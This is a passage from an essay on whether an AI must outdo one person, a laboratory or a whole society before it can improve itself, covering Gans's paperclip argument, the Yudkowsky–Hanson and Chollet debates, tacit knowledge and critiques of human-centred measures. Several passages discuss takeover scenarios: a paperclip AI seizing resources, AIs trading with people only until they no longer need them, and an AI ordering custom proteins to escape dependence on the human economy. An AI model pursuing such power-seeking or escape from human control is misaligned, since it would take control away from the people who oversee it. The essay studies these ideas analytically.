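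Researchers have measured this kind of interference most carefully with languages. Adding languages to a model can make it worse at the ones it already handles, an effect they call the "curse of multilinguality". *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a severe case in fixed-size models trained to rewrite informal spellings in standard form. On average, the models did best with two or three languages. By 12 languages, performance had fallen by about 40 per cent, and extra training data did not make up for it. Larger studies of general language modelling, such as *ATLAS* (2025), find a milder penalty from limited model size, partly offset because languages also help each other.

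A developer can reduce interference by dividing labour inside the model. A "mixture of experts" contains many small networks, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones as the number of languages rose from 12 to 200. Prediction errors went up in both, but having 32 experts cut the increase by 83 per cent. These models can also hold a lot of knowledge without using all of it at every step. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3 per cent, for each token (a word or part of a word). The experts inside a model avoid some problems of human teams, such as retirement and disputes over credit, but the router still has to send the work to the right ones.

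Computing power is another limit that machines share with people. Even if training happens once, every running copy costs money, so Babbage's point about matching workers to tasks still applies. Using a huge general model for work that a small one can do is wasteful. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that small models specially trained to classify relations between words scored 0.88 on that task, against 0.70 for far more expensive frontier models. A developer with a fixed amount of hardware might therefore want a mix of models even if one model could do everything.

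Coordination costs also remain when several copies work together. The common goal Bostrom had in mind might prevent shirking and disputes over shares, but copies can still misunderstand each other, duplicate work or produce parts that don't fit together, as experiments with teams of AI agents have shown.

In Becker and Murphy's formula, the biggest change for machines would be in θ, the gain from spending more time learning each task. People have to ration their learning time, but a copy of a broadly trained model starts with all its skills. In the earlier example, lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks the best team from 25 members to one. The owner might still run thousands of copies to finish sooner, but they would be interchangeable generalists dividing up the work, and would depend on each other far less than human specialists do.

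Narrow assignments can still help copies that have identical training. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models from 2025, and most scored 10 to 30 per cent lower in a general setting covering several kinds of task than in settings built for one kind. Each model's weights were the same throughout, so the loss came from the working conditions. An owner could partly specialise such copies without new training by giving each one its own tools and instructions.

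### Would a self-improving AI need specialists?

The economist Gans (2018) applied the division of labour to recursive self-improvement in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, first circulated in November 2017. He considered Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. Gans argued that such an AI might refrain from seeking power, because it would have to create other AIs to gain power and could not control them.

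The argument takes place in an imaginary economy where stronger agents can take whatever they want from weaker ones. The paperclip AI starts with no power, and Gans makes two assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

If the paperclip AI switches on a power-seeking AI, the new AI will be stronger and have a different goal. It will keep everything it seizes, so the paperclip AI will make no paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch on the power-seeking AI. The paperclip AI faces the same problem controlling its specialists as people face controlling it.

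An AI that only does research, by contrast, gathers no power, so the paperclip AI can safely use any number of them. Gans's argument is therefore a reason to doubt a takeover but not an intelligence explosion, because the research that drives the explosion could go ahead. His first assumption is the part that matters for the question of thresholds. If it is true, a machine that surpasses every individual still has to become an organisation before it can improve itself.

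Gans based this assumption on Babbage. He accepted that one AI could do its own research and gather its own power, but expected a specialist to do each job better and faster. He then assumed that specialists were the *only* way, and his result depends on this stronger claim. Even if a general AI improved itself more slowly than a group of specialists could, it would still improve, and it would not have to create new agents that might threaten it.

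Some developers now train specialist models and then combine them into one, which Gans did not consider. For its V4 models, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single model. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers, and the teacher for that subject computes probabilities for the next token at each step. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this avoided the drop in performance that often occurs when developers average the specialists' weights or train one model on everything at once. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several other developers that train specialists and then unify them.

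This supports part of Gans's assumption, because developers find it useful to train specialists with targeted goals. But the specialists don't have to remain separate agents, since the developer can delete them once the student has learned from them. A temporary specialist that never leaves the training cluster is much less of a threat to the AI than an independent one with its own resources.

The merged models can do a wide range of work. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialists into one model in the same way. The result scored 86.8 on 170 office tasks from 58 occupations, including law, accounting and infection control. DeepSeek's larger V4 model, more than six times its size, scored 86.9. Upstage's engineers knew the merged model could gain in one field by losing in another, and they aimed to match their specialists,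 not surpass them. The tasks did not include building the next model, so the scores show that one model can hold many specialities but not that it can improve itself.

If specialisation were the only route to high performance, specialised models should beat general ones consistently. In practice the results go both ways:

- On questions about scientific experiments in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent and four science models 25.0 per cent. The two groups also differed in size and training, which could explain the gap.
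- A test on photographs of wounds, *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), allows a closer comparison. Neither medical version of Google's Gemma model did better than the ordinary Gemma 3, and the general chatbots ChatGPT and Claude beat all the medical models.
- On research problems about materials in *FrontierMat* (2026), special training raised a fairly small model from 36.7 to 55.4 per cent. That put it level with OpenAI's much more general GPT-6 Astra, at 53.7 per cent.

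Specialised training can therefore let a small model match a leading general model in the small model's field, but a general model can often reach the same level without such training. This makes specialisation more a way to save computing power than a requirement for improvement, so Gans's first assumption looks too strong as he stated it.

He anticipated part of this objection. If an AI could learn new skills while committing itself to its original goals, he wrote, his reassuring result would no longer hold and the paperclip AI could seek power. Merging specialists shows how an AI might gain the skills without employing anyone. It doesn't show whether the AI would keep its original goals, because people at DeepSeek and Upstage chose the teachers and judged the results. An AI that did this to itself would have to make sure it hadn't picked up its teachers' goals along with their skills.

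## 2008 to 2018: the argument that a machine must match a society of specialists

Gans assumed that a self-improving AI would have to employ specialist AIs. Other writers in the decade to 2018 argued that it would need much more, because people build AI with the help of a whole society, including its chip factories, its textbooks and its experts in hundreds of fields. Their arguments differ in detail but come down to four steps:

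1. Communities of specialists build AI, using tools and knowledge they inherited.
2. No individual could build it alone.
3. So an AI that only equals one individual could not build it alone either.
4. So an AI must match the whole community before it can improve itself as fast as people improve it.

If "match" means making as much progress in AI as the community makes, step 4 is true almost by definition, because a machine that makes less progress is improving itself more slowly than people improve it. The dispute is over how much more capable than one person a machine must be to make that much progress. The word "alone" also matters a lot, since a developer has no reason to make its machine work alone.

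### What it takes to build an intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued for the first two steps in a 2017 essay. He wrote that none of the billions of people who have ever lived had designed an intelligence greater than their own. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, with the help of books, computers, mathematics and the internet. He then asked whether that AI could develop AI greater than itself, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

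Magnus Vinding made a similar case in his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024), but started from tools. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) sorts the tools Vinding had in mind into five kinds: cognitive tools such as the brain's machinery for language, anatomical tools such as vocal cords, physical tools, ideas people learn from each other, and companies that let someone order a laptop no one person could build. Vinding claimed that a tribe of thirty humans, without the knowledge of earlier generations, would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. He thought humans stand apart because they can pass on information, mostly through language, so millions can each add a little to a shared stock.

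In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already offered a counterexample to the idea that only a community can produce an intelligence. Natural selection produced human beings without foresight, theories or a community of researchers, by brute force, trying something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with less insight than a computer scientist might still improve itself if it tried many more designs and used each improvement to find the next, which natural selection could not do. But he acknowledged that this might take more computing power than anyone could afford. In that case, he wrote, AI would be like mice trying to redesign mice, and people would have to do most of the work until AI could do real computer science.

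Yudkowsky also replied that humans became much smarter than chimpanzees even though chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings. A chimpanzee that grows up in a city full of libraries doesn't become an engineer, so some of the difference must lie in the individual brain. Vinding agreed that the brain is necessary but didn't accept that it is enough.

In 2017 Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor published a conversation about Vinding's views. It included the suggestion that a mind above a certain level can suddenly reap all the benefits of culture, and that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. Vinding answered in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* that people differ a lot in how much they get out of culture, often for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as good looks. He compared intelligence to a country's GDP, a single number that is informative but depends on countless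 things. Nobody fears that GDP will explode once it reaches a certain level. If Vinding is right, no single score could mark the start of an intelligence explosion, but AI researchers can still see which of a laboratory's tasks a machine can do.

### From one person to one machine

Step 3 rests on the assumption that a machine as able as a person would have a person's limits. Chollet supported this assumption by observing that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann is weak evidence of how far minds can differ.

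Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. People had built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and no individual could have reinvented it all and then beaten the best players. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play in three days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky concluded that a single machine might still master a problem on which civilisation has spent great effort, and he asked why AI design would be an exception.

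One possible reason is that a Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules settle who won each one. AI researchers have no test as quick and exact. To find out whether a new training method works, they often have to run it on scarce chips for days or weeks, and the results may be hard to interpret. Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, are more like Go because a computer can time the result. A community of researchers designed AlphaGo Zero and ran it on Google's chips, so it shows that a machine can outdo a community at a task, but not yet at building such machines.

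A machine with the ability of one person may start with far more knowledge than a person does. Kosoy, an AI safety researcher who commented on Sotala's post, pointed out that an AI would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge at its disposal. Vinding's tribe of thirty is therefore a poor model for it. A closer model is a person who has learned all of that knowledge and remembers it. This narrows the gap between one machine and a community but doesn't close it, because even that person couldn't build a modern AI system alone in one lifetime.

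Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish two abilities that step 3 treats as one. "Intelligence" is an individual's cognitive capacity, which has changed little over human history. "Techne" is a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology, and it has improved enormously. A machine with human intelligence might have very little techne. They also argue that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines would take a long time to cross the human range.

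Suppose a machine's score doubles every year. If the least able person scores 90 and the most able 110, the machine goes from the bottom of the human range to the top in under four months. If human scores run from 10 to 1,000, it takes more than six and a half years. But this calculation holds the doubling time fixed, and in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would shrink. A wide human range gives people more warning before machines overtake the most capable person, but it doesn't show that progress will stay slow.

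Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether a system was an individual. If a hundred agents cooperated so well that outsiders saw one set of goals, he thought the practical consequences would be the same as with one agent. In 2013 he had used the word "agency" for both, so he could expect a single AI to set off an explosion without denying that it might be a community on the inside.

### How much work a community really does

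Even if a machine has to match the whole community, that may be easier than it looks. Yudkowsky started with a naive estimate of humanity's computing power. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 times as many synapses firing about 100 times a second, perform roughly 10^26 operations per second, far more than any computer could in 2013. But most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on AI. AI researchers also have to sleep, spend years at school, sit in meetings, and explain to each other in words what they have already worked out.

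If 1,000 researchers work 40 hours a week, spend a third of that time on the actual problem, and duplicate half of each other's work, they get about as much done as 40 people who work on it around the clock and never duplicate each other's work. The fractions are invented, but Yudkowsky lists each of these kinds of loss. He suspected that once all the losses were counted, a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy enough computing power to match civilisation's effort on the problem.

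Kosoy thought that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because communication is limited and coordination takes effort. A single AI might therefore be far more intelligent than all of humanity, though Kosoy considered it just as possible that the first superhuman AIs would be worse than human society in some ways.

Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and "the World" as evidence that groups scale badly. More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, advised by five strong players, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The World played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's estimate, he had about one ten-thousandth as many synapses as his opponents. However, Kasparov was reading the World's discussion forum during the game, while his opponents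 couldn't see his analysis. Yudkowsky admitted in an update to his 2013 paper that this substantially weakened the evidence, but he used the game again in 2017 without this caveat.

His evidence from science is broader but vaguer. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, yet it seemed to him that science changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. A start-up with ten people often seems about as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand. He blamed this mostly on human institutions, and expected a single AI spreading onto more hardware to avoid their problems.

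But he also set out two explanations that would apply equally to machines. One is that the problems get harder as fast as new scientists arrive. The other is that discoveries build on earlier discoveries, so extra people have to wait for the next result. If either is the main cause, a machine could match the community fairly easily and then, like the community, gain little from adding more minds.

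In Becker and Murphy's model of the division of labour, by contrast, a headcount can understate a team's output, since 25 specialists might produce as much as 69 people working alone. Both effects could be real, because specialisation makes each researcher more productive while sleep, meetings and duplicated work waste much of the gain. Neither Yudkowsky nor Kosoy measured which effect is larger in AI research.

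Yudkowsky's estimate of what would start an explosion is closer to the group threshold than his reputation suggests. He thought that Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses everyone at everything, was far more than an explosion needed. His upper limit was an artificial von Neumann that explored computer science in more depth, and along more parallel lines, than all previous AI designers together. If even that machine couldn't build its own superior, he reasoned, people couldn't either. His median estimate was well below that limit and above an improved version of the automated design programs of 2013. That range includes machines far weaker than one good researcher as well as machines that could replace a large laboratory.

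The roboticist and nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall valued communities mainly for their ability to keep learning, rather than for how much work they do. AI researchers had tried for fifty years to write programs that could keep improving themselves, but all of the programs had stopped improving. Many researchers came to call the idea of such a program the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, replied that the scientific community is a learning system with no apparent upper limit. Individual scientists get set in their ways as they age, but a field can still adopt a new view when someone like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, turns out to be right and almost everyone else wrong. Hall worried that a single artificial mind, even one that never aged, might become stuck in one way of thinking.

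Hall concluded that self-improvement could go on without limit only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. This would make any explosion slower than many people imagined. But he argued that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build one that emulated the scientific community. That makes the step from one person to a community sound easy, although he did not explain how to make sure that the machine's community would include someone like Wegener.

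### Trading with the rest of the world

In 2008 Hall argued that an AI would do better to join the economy than to improve itself in isolation. He made this argument in "Engineering Utopia", a talk at a workshop after AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He pointed out that while one AI worked on its own software, the rest of the economy would be improving software too, so the AI would gain more by concentrating on what it did best and buying everything else.

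Suppose an AI working full-time can improve either its software by 10 per cent a month or its chips by 1 per cent, while the chip industry improves chips by 3 per cent a month. If the AI divides its time equally, its software improves by 5 per cent a month and its chips by half a per cent. If it works only on software and earns enough from sales to buy new chips, its software improves by 10 per cent and its chips by 3 per cent. The AI does not need to match the chip industry, so we can learn little from the four-step argument about how fast such an AI will improve.

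Hall also objected to stories in which one AI takes off overnight. He called many of them circular because they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point" (quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement*, 2015). In his view, the AI in these stories must already be vastly superhuman to make the improvements that are supposed to make it superhuman.

But Hall thought a community of AIs could take off. They would share ideas with each other much faster than with people, and he imagined their numbers growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. Sotala explained why they might stop dealing with people. To a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, a job that another digital mind finishes in what feels like an hour would feel like a month and a half if a human did it. In *Human-AGI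 Integration and Trade*, a later essay that draws on Hall, the AIs likewise buy from people only until they have absorbed all human technology. Kosoy also expected an AI to cooperate only until it had prepared something better.

Hall's picture is close to the one the economist Robin Hanson defended in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on a blog. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops tools that make its own toolmakers more productive and keeps the best ones to itself until it is ready to take over the world. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan would work, since tools have always helped people make better tools and such bursts of improvement usually run out. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would improve its own work. The team invented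 the computer mouse but never outpaced the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky later described Hanson's position as being that no one agent supplies more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and that the arrival of AIs equal to humans would not change this. He added that Hanson hadn't confirmed this summary. Hanson still predicted, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he had earlier suggested that the world economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year. He expected the whole economy to accelerate together, with no single machine far ahead of the rest.

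Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on whether improvements spread. The richest countries don't keep pulling further ahead of all the others, because poorer countries can catch up by importing knowledge. But the ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to another species. If AI projects use designs too different to share improvements, or keep their methods secret, one project could pull away from the others too. He also pointed out, against the argument from trade, that an AI that made a discovery powerful enough to put it permanently ahead would gain more by using it than by selling it at any price.

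He leaned towards a single winner, though the success of open-source chess programs made him take Hanson's view more seriously. Conditions in 2026 partly support both views. Leading developers keep their best methods secret, as Yudkowsky expected, but most build their models on much the same basic design, which makes ideas easier to transfer. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment because it might help other developers go faster, so it was keeping a secret that it believed would work elsewhere.

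The argument is much weaker if a machine can work with people instead of replacing them. A machine exactly as capable as one of a laboratory's 1,000 specialists would be useful on its first day if it joined the laboratory. Working alone with a copy of the laboratory's files, it would need 1,000 years to do what the laboratory does in one, and it couldn't do most of the work at all unless it learned the other specialities.

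The machine doesn't even have to equal one specialist overall, since a tool that only writes code can speed up a whole laboratory. The laboratory uses some of that extra speed to build the machine's successor, which might take over more of the work. Step 3 is still true, because the machine couldn't build its successor alone, but it doesn't need to while people are doing the rest of the work. It has to match the whole community only when people no longer do any of the work, and by then they may have spent years helping to improve it.

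### Feedback loops that did not explode

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist and improve themselves. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes his main example, the chip maker Intel. Hundreds of people and many computers design each new Intel chip. The faster chips then go into the computers used to design the next generation, so those computers can run better simulations and do more of the work. No individual could match this system, and it uses its own products to improve itself, but it never produced an intelligence explosion. Naam noted that growth at Intel, Google and most other large technology companies slows as they get bigger.

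This doesn't contradict any of the four steps, but it shows that they are incomplete. Even a system that has long outperformed every individual may not accelerate, so matching the community would not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

Naam's evidence about company growth is weaker, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of its technology. Intel's chips improved exponentially for decades, even in years when its sales did not. The people designing those chips also stayed much the same. As Yudkowsky observed in 2013, no one has yet been able to use the profits from an invention to make human brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI that invents things could improve itself.

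He also thought it mattered how long each pass through the loop took, and illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of short-lived by-products, and the reaction could not grow without them. It therefore took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had led to 1.0006 new ones each, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

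Intel's loop has long delays because a new generation of chips takes years to design and needs new factories. Yudkowsky expected an AI to put off such slow investments and start with its own software, where it could use each improvement immediately. When Chollet pointed out that mechanical engineering, armies and investors also build on their own success, Yudkowsky similarly answered that some feedback loops run much faster than others. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the 2008 debate, doubted that such self-improvement was new, arguing that brains had always helped to shape later brains, because people choose their partners, and that the computer industry had been improving itself for decades.

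Vinding replied that faster software development would only move the bottleneck. With a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon depend on chip production and energy, and therefore on the growth of the whole economy. In his view, whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on whether the economy can grow explosively.

Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would slow progress but thought it could still be very fast. In his reply to Chollet, he guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but still had to wait for their computers, progress might be 50 times as fast, which would fit a year's work into about a week. He offered no calculation for the 50, so it is only an intuition about how heavily AI research depends on thinking.

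In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed judging what holds a field back by whether its equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night, which he took to mean that they are short of researchers' time rather than equipment. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. The developers of leading AI models run their chips day and night. By Yudkowsky's test, AI research now looks more like astronomy than he assumed, and faster researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

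Physical work could cause longer delays. Another commenter on Sotala's post argued that manufacturing and transport would rule out an explosion within minutes or days, and might stretch it over decades. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could avoid these delays if it could predict how proteins fold. It might order custom proteins from a laboratory by email and use them to build microscopic factories, so that it no longer needed most of the human economy. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, but that alone had not been enough to produce such factories by 2026. This doesn't refute the scenario, because designing a working molecular machine is much harder than predicting a protein's shape, and AlphaFold wasn't a general AI trying to escape its dependence on people.

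### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Vinding had another reason to think that machines would depend on people for a long time. He argued that most of what people do in the economy isn't written down anywhere. Workers know which knobs to turn on an oil rig, and almost everyone can read a face, but few could write down exactly how they do it. A machine can't work out this tacit knowledge from a few principles or learn it from a library, so Vinding expected that any system built to expand the economy would have to rely on the people who had it or learn it by trial and error. If he is right, Kosoy's point about inherited knowledge covers only part of what a community knows.

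Sotala found this less convincing in 2017 than he would have a few years earlier. He argued that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, and that machines were getting good at that. Computers already beat people at recognising faces, and were starting to match them at reading emotions and spotting rare genetic syndromes from facial features. DeepMind had improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 per cent, even though skilled engineers had already worked hard to improve it.

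The main obstacle was data. Sotala cited a rule of thumb that a program needed at least 10 million labelled examples to match human performance. But he expected businesses to install more sensors and reorganise around the data machines needed, so the old tacit knowledge would become obsolete before anyone had to copy it. Amazon already arranged its warehouses in a way that made little sense to people, and workers followed directions from software. The electronics assembler Foxconn was automating its factories, and Uber wanted to replace its drivers.

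Sotala's examples have had mixed results since then, with data-centre cooling doing best. By 2018 Google had moved from following the system's recommendations to letting it control the cooling directly, under human supervision. But in 2022 Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its face-analysis software, partly because experts disagree about how well a face reveals what someone feels.

Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, but its rival Waymo went on to run a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities. Driverless cars have still had trouble with situations that most people handle without instructions. In San Francisco some blocked fire engines, and in 2023 one drove into wet concrete.

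Factories have been slower still. Mercedes-Benz was only starting to try out humanoid robots in 2024, seven years after Sotala wrote.

The rule about 10 million labelled examples is now outdated, in a way that supports his argument. Language models learn from unlabelled text and can then do many new tasks when given a few examples or an instruction. This has worked best for skills that leave a written record. In 2007 Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well, because programmers publish large amounts of code and a computer can check whether a program runs. Driving depends more on things that drivers don't write down.

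The tacit knowledge of AI researchers matters first for an intelligence explosion. Oil workers' knowledge matters later, if AI has to expand the physical economy without people. Much of an AI laboratory's work leaves traces in code, messages and records of past experiments, which its models could learn from. Research taste is harder to capture, because records show which experiment a good researcher chose but often not why she rejected the others, though an AI working with her could ask.

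## 2012 to 2026: objections to measuring machines against people at all

Some critics think it is a mistake to measure AI against people at all, whether the standard is one clever person, a laboratory or a whole society. If they are right, an intelligence explosion may have no threshold that can be defined by human ability, and debating whether AI must outperform one person or many will not help anyone find where it starts.

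### A measure that people devised

Chalmers reports that Daniel Dennett, one of these critics, complained in 2012 that human-centred measures distort what people are trying to measure.

People find long multiplication hard and recognising a friend easy, so they admire the first skill more, although computers took decades longer to learn the second. They also change their standards for intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that chess once seemed a high point of human intellect, but people demoted it after machines mastered it.

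Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure still captures something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would be enormously significant. He added that his argument might also work with a less human-centred measure.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of the second kind in 2007, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that this definition applies equally to people and machines. They think it captures what matters for control, because when two agents' goals conflict, the one with the much higher score will usually win. The mathematical version adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. This measure doesn't use people as the standard, but someone still has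 to choose the language for describing environments. That choice affects how simple each environment is, and therefore its weight, so it can change which of two agents scores higher.

Chalmers's first reply explains why an explosion would matter, but it doesn't help to predict one. Predicting one requires a measure that tracks the ability to build AI, and IQ may not track it. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this is little evidence of how well they would handle other kinds of task.

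Other human-centred measures are more useful. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert, and found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Using human time must distort some comparisons, because a task can take a person a week if it involves a lot of reading, which a machine does in minutes. But a developer that wants to know how much of its engineers' work it can hand over to AI needs a measure in human time.

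Even a measure that everyone accepts can make the same progress look fast or slow, depending on the scale. If a chess program gains 60 rating points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against any given opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.4 each year. Chalmers admitted in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted it to scales that fit people's intuitions about intelligence, so it again depends on human judgment. Sceptics have the same difficulty. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, but that comparison also depends on the scale.

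### Why the human level?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow. He noted that Copernicus had shown that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin that humans differ little from apes. He likewise saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, though he allowed that there might be one elsewhere. He also asked whether the machine had to beat the average person or the cleverest who ever lived.

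Some people who expect an intelligence explosion answer that humans are special because no other animal can design new intelligence. Walsh called this circular because it assumes that humans are clever enough to build a machine that could start the explosion, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Even if humans built a superhuman machine, it might not be capable enough to start one.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Yampolskiy accepted that nobody knows the minimum intelligence a system needs to improve itself. A system below human level might be able to do it, or human level might be too low, since people can read their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

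He nevertheless offered a reason to treat the human level as special. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But a 1982 home computer with unlimited memory could do the same, and no home computer started an intelligence explosion. The thesis sets no limit on how long a computation takes, so it doesn't show what a system can do soon enough to start an explosion.

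Everitt and colleagues cite the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that people can change their "software" by learning but inherit their "hardware", whereas an artificial general intelligence could redesign both. This could let machines improve much faster than people. But the advantage comes from being a machine and doesn't depend on reaching human level.

A better answer to Walsh is that the human level matters here only because people now do the research. Suppose every project has ten equally long steps and AI does nine of them instantly. The laboratory works ten times as fast, but its output still depends on how many people it can hire for the tenth step. Once AI can do that step too, the laboratory can expand by buying chips.

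This also means the machine has to match the people who work on AI, at whichever part of their work is hardest to automate. It doesn't have to match the average person or the cleverest person in history, unless they work on AI. If a different specialist does the hardest part in each project, the machine has to match all of them, so the standard is closer to a whole laboratory than to one person.

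The threshold also depends on cost. A machine as good as a researcher but 50 times as expensive would replace nobody, while a slightly worse one at a hundredth of the researcher's salary might replace many researchers. Machines could therefore reach the threshold because chips got cheaper, without becoming any cleverer.

Chalmers had moved towards this narrower comparison by 2019, when he debated Dennett. In the transcript, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Chalmers stressed a machine's skill at designing AI, and expected the machine to pass the human level within a year or two of reaching it. Walsh's question still applies, because the humans who design AI are a large group.

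### Ten research skills

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. After 200 years of industry, machines can beat any human at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

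Kelly also listed some of the kinds of mind that might exist. One kind of mind could imagine a greater mind but not build it. A second could build a greater mind, but that mind could not build a greater one. A third could build a greater mind that could build an even greater one. Only the third could start an intelligence explosion, and a general intelligence score would not distinguish it from the other two.

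Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it has superhuman abilities but also fails in ways few people would. To give a system one score, someone has to divide thinking into types of task, weight them and combine the results. An equally plausible scheme could give a very different score. They expect AI's abilities to stay uneven, without AI ever passing through a stage at which it is roughly like a person.

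An invented example shows how this affects the single-person threshold. Suppose a research project needs ten skills, and an expert spends ten days on the work for each. A machine is ten times as fast as the expert at six of them, including coding, statistics and reading earlier work, and matches the expert at two. The last two are choosing the question and noticing that a result is too good to be true. The machine needs so many attempts at these that each takes it 100 days, while a novice takes 40.

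| Who does the work | Days for each of six skills | Days for each of two skills | Days for each of the last two | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 days |
| Novice | 40 | 40 | 40 | 400 days |
| Machine | 1 | 10 | 100 | 226 days |
| Machine, with a novice for the last two | 1 | 10 | 40 | 106 days |
| Machine, with an expert for the last two | 1 | 10 | 10 | 46 days |

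Whether the machine is smarter than one human depends on which of several correct comparisons we use, and none of them is the natural one. Averaged over the ten skills, the machine is about six times as fast as the expert, and it wins at more skills than it loses. But it takes more than twice as long to finish the project, and at its worst skills it is slower than a beginner.

The best comparison depends on the work. If another project needs only a tenth as much of the last two skills, the expert takes 82 days and the machine 46, so the same machine now beats the same expert. The example also shows how much a little human help can matter. With a novice for the two weak skills, the machine nearly keeps up with the expert, though neither could do so alone. (The figures assume that handing work over takes no time.)

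A strange machine could therefore do more of some kinds of work than a laboratory while being worse than a beginner at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with a related warning that anyone who expects human-like AI to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

They also warn against judging a system by one test. A system with broad ability can still make a ridiculous mistake, just as intelligent people are fooled by optical illusions, and a narrow system can do brilliantly on one kind of task. In AI research, though, a single weakness may matter more than they suggest. If every project needs a skill that the machine lacks, people have to supply it however well the machine does everything else.

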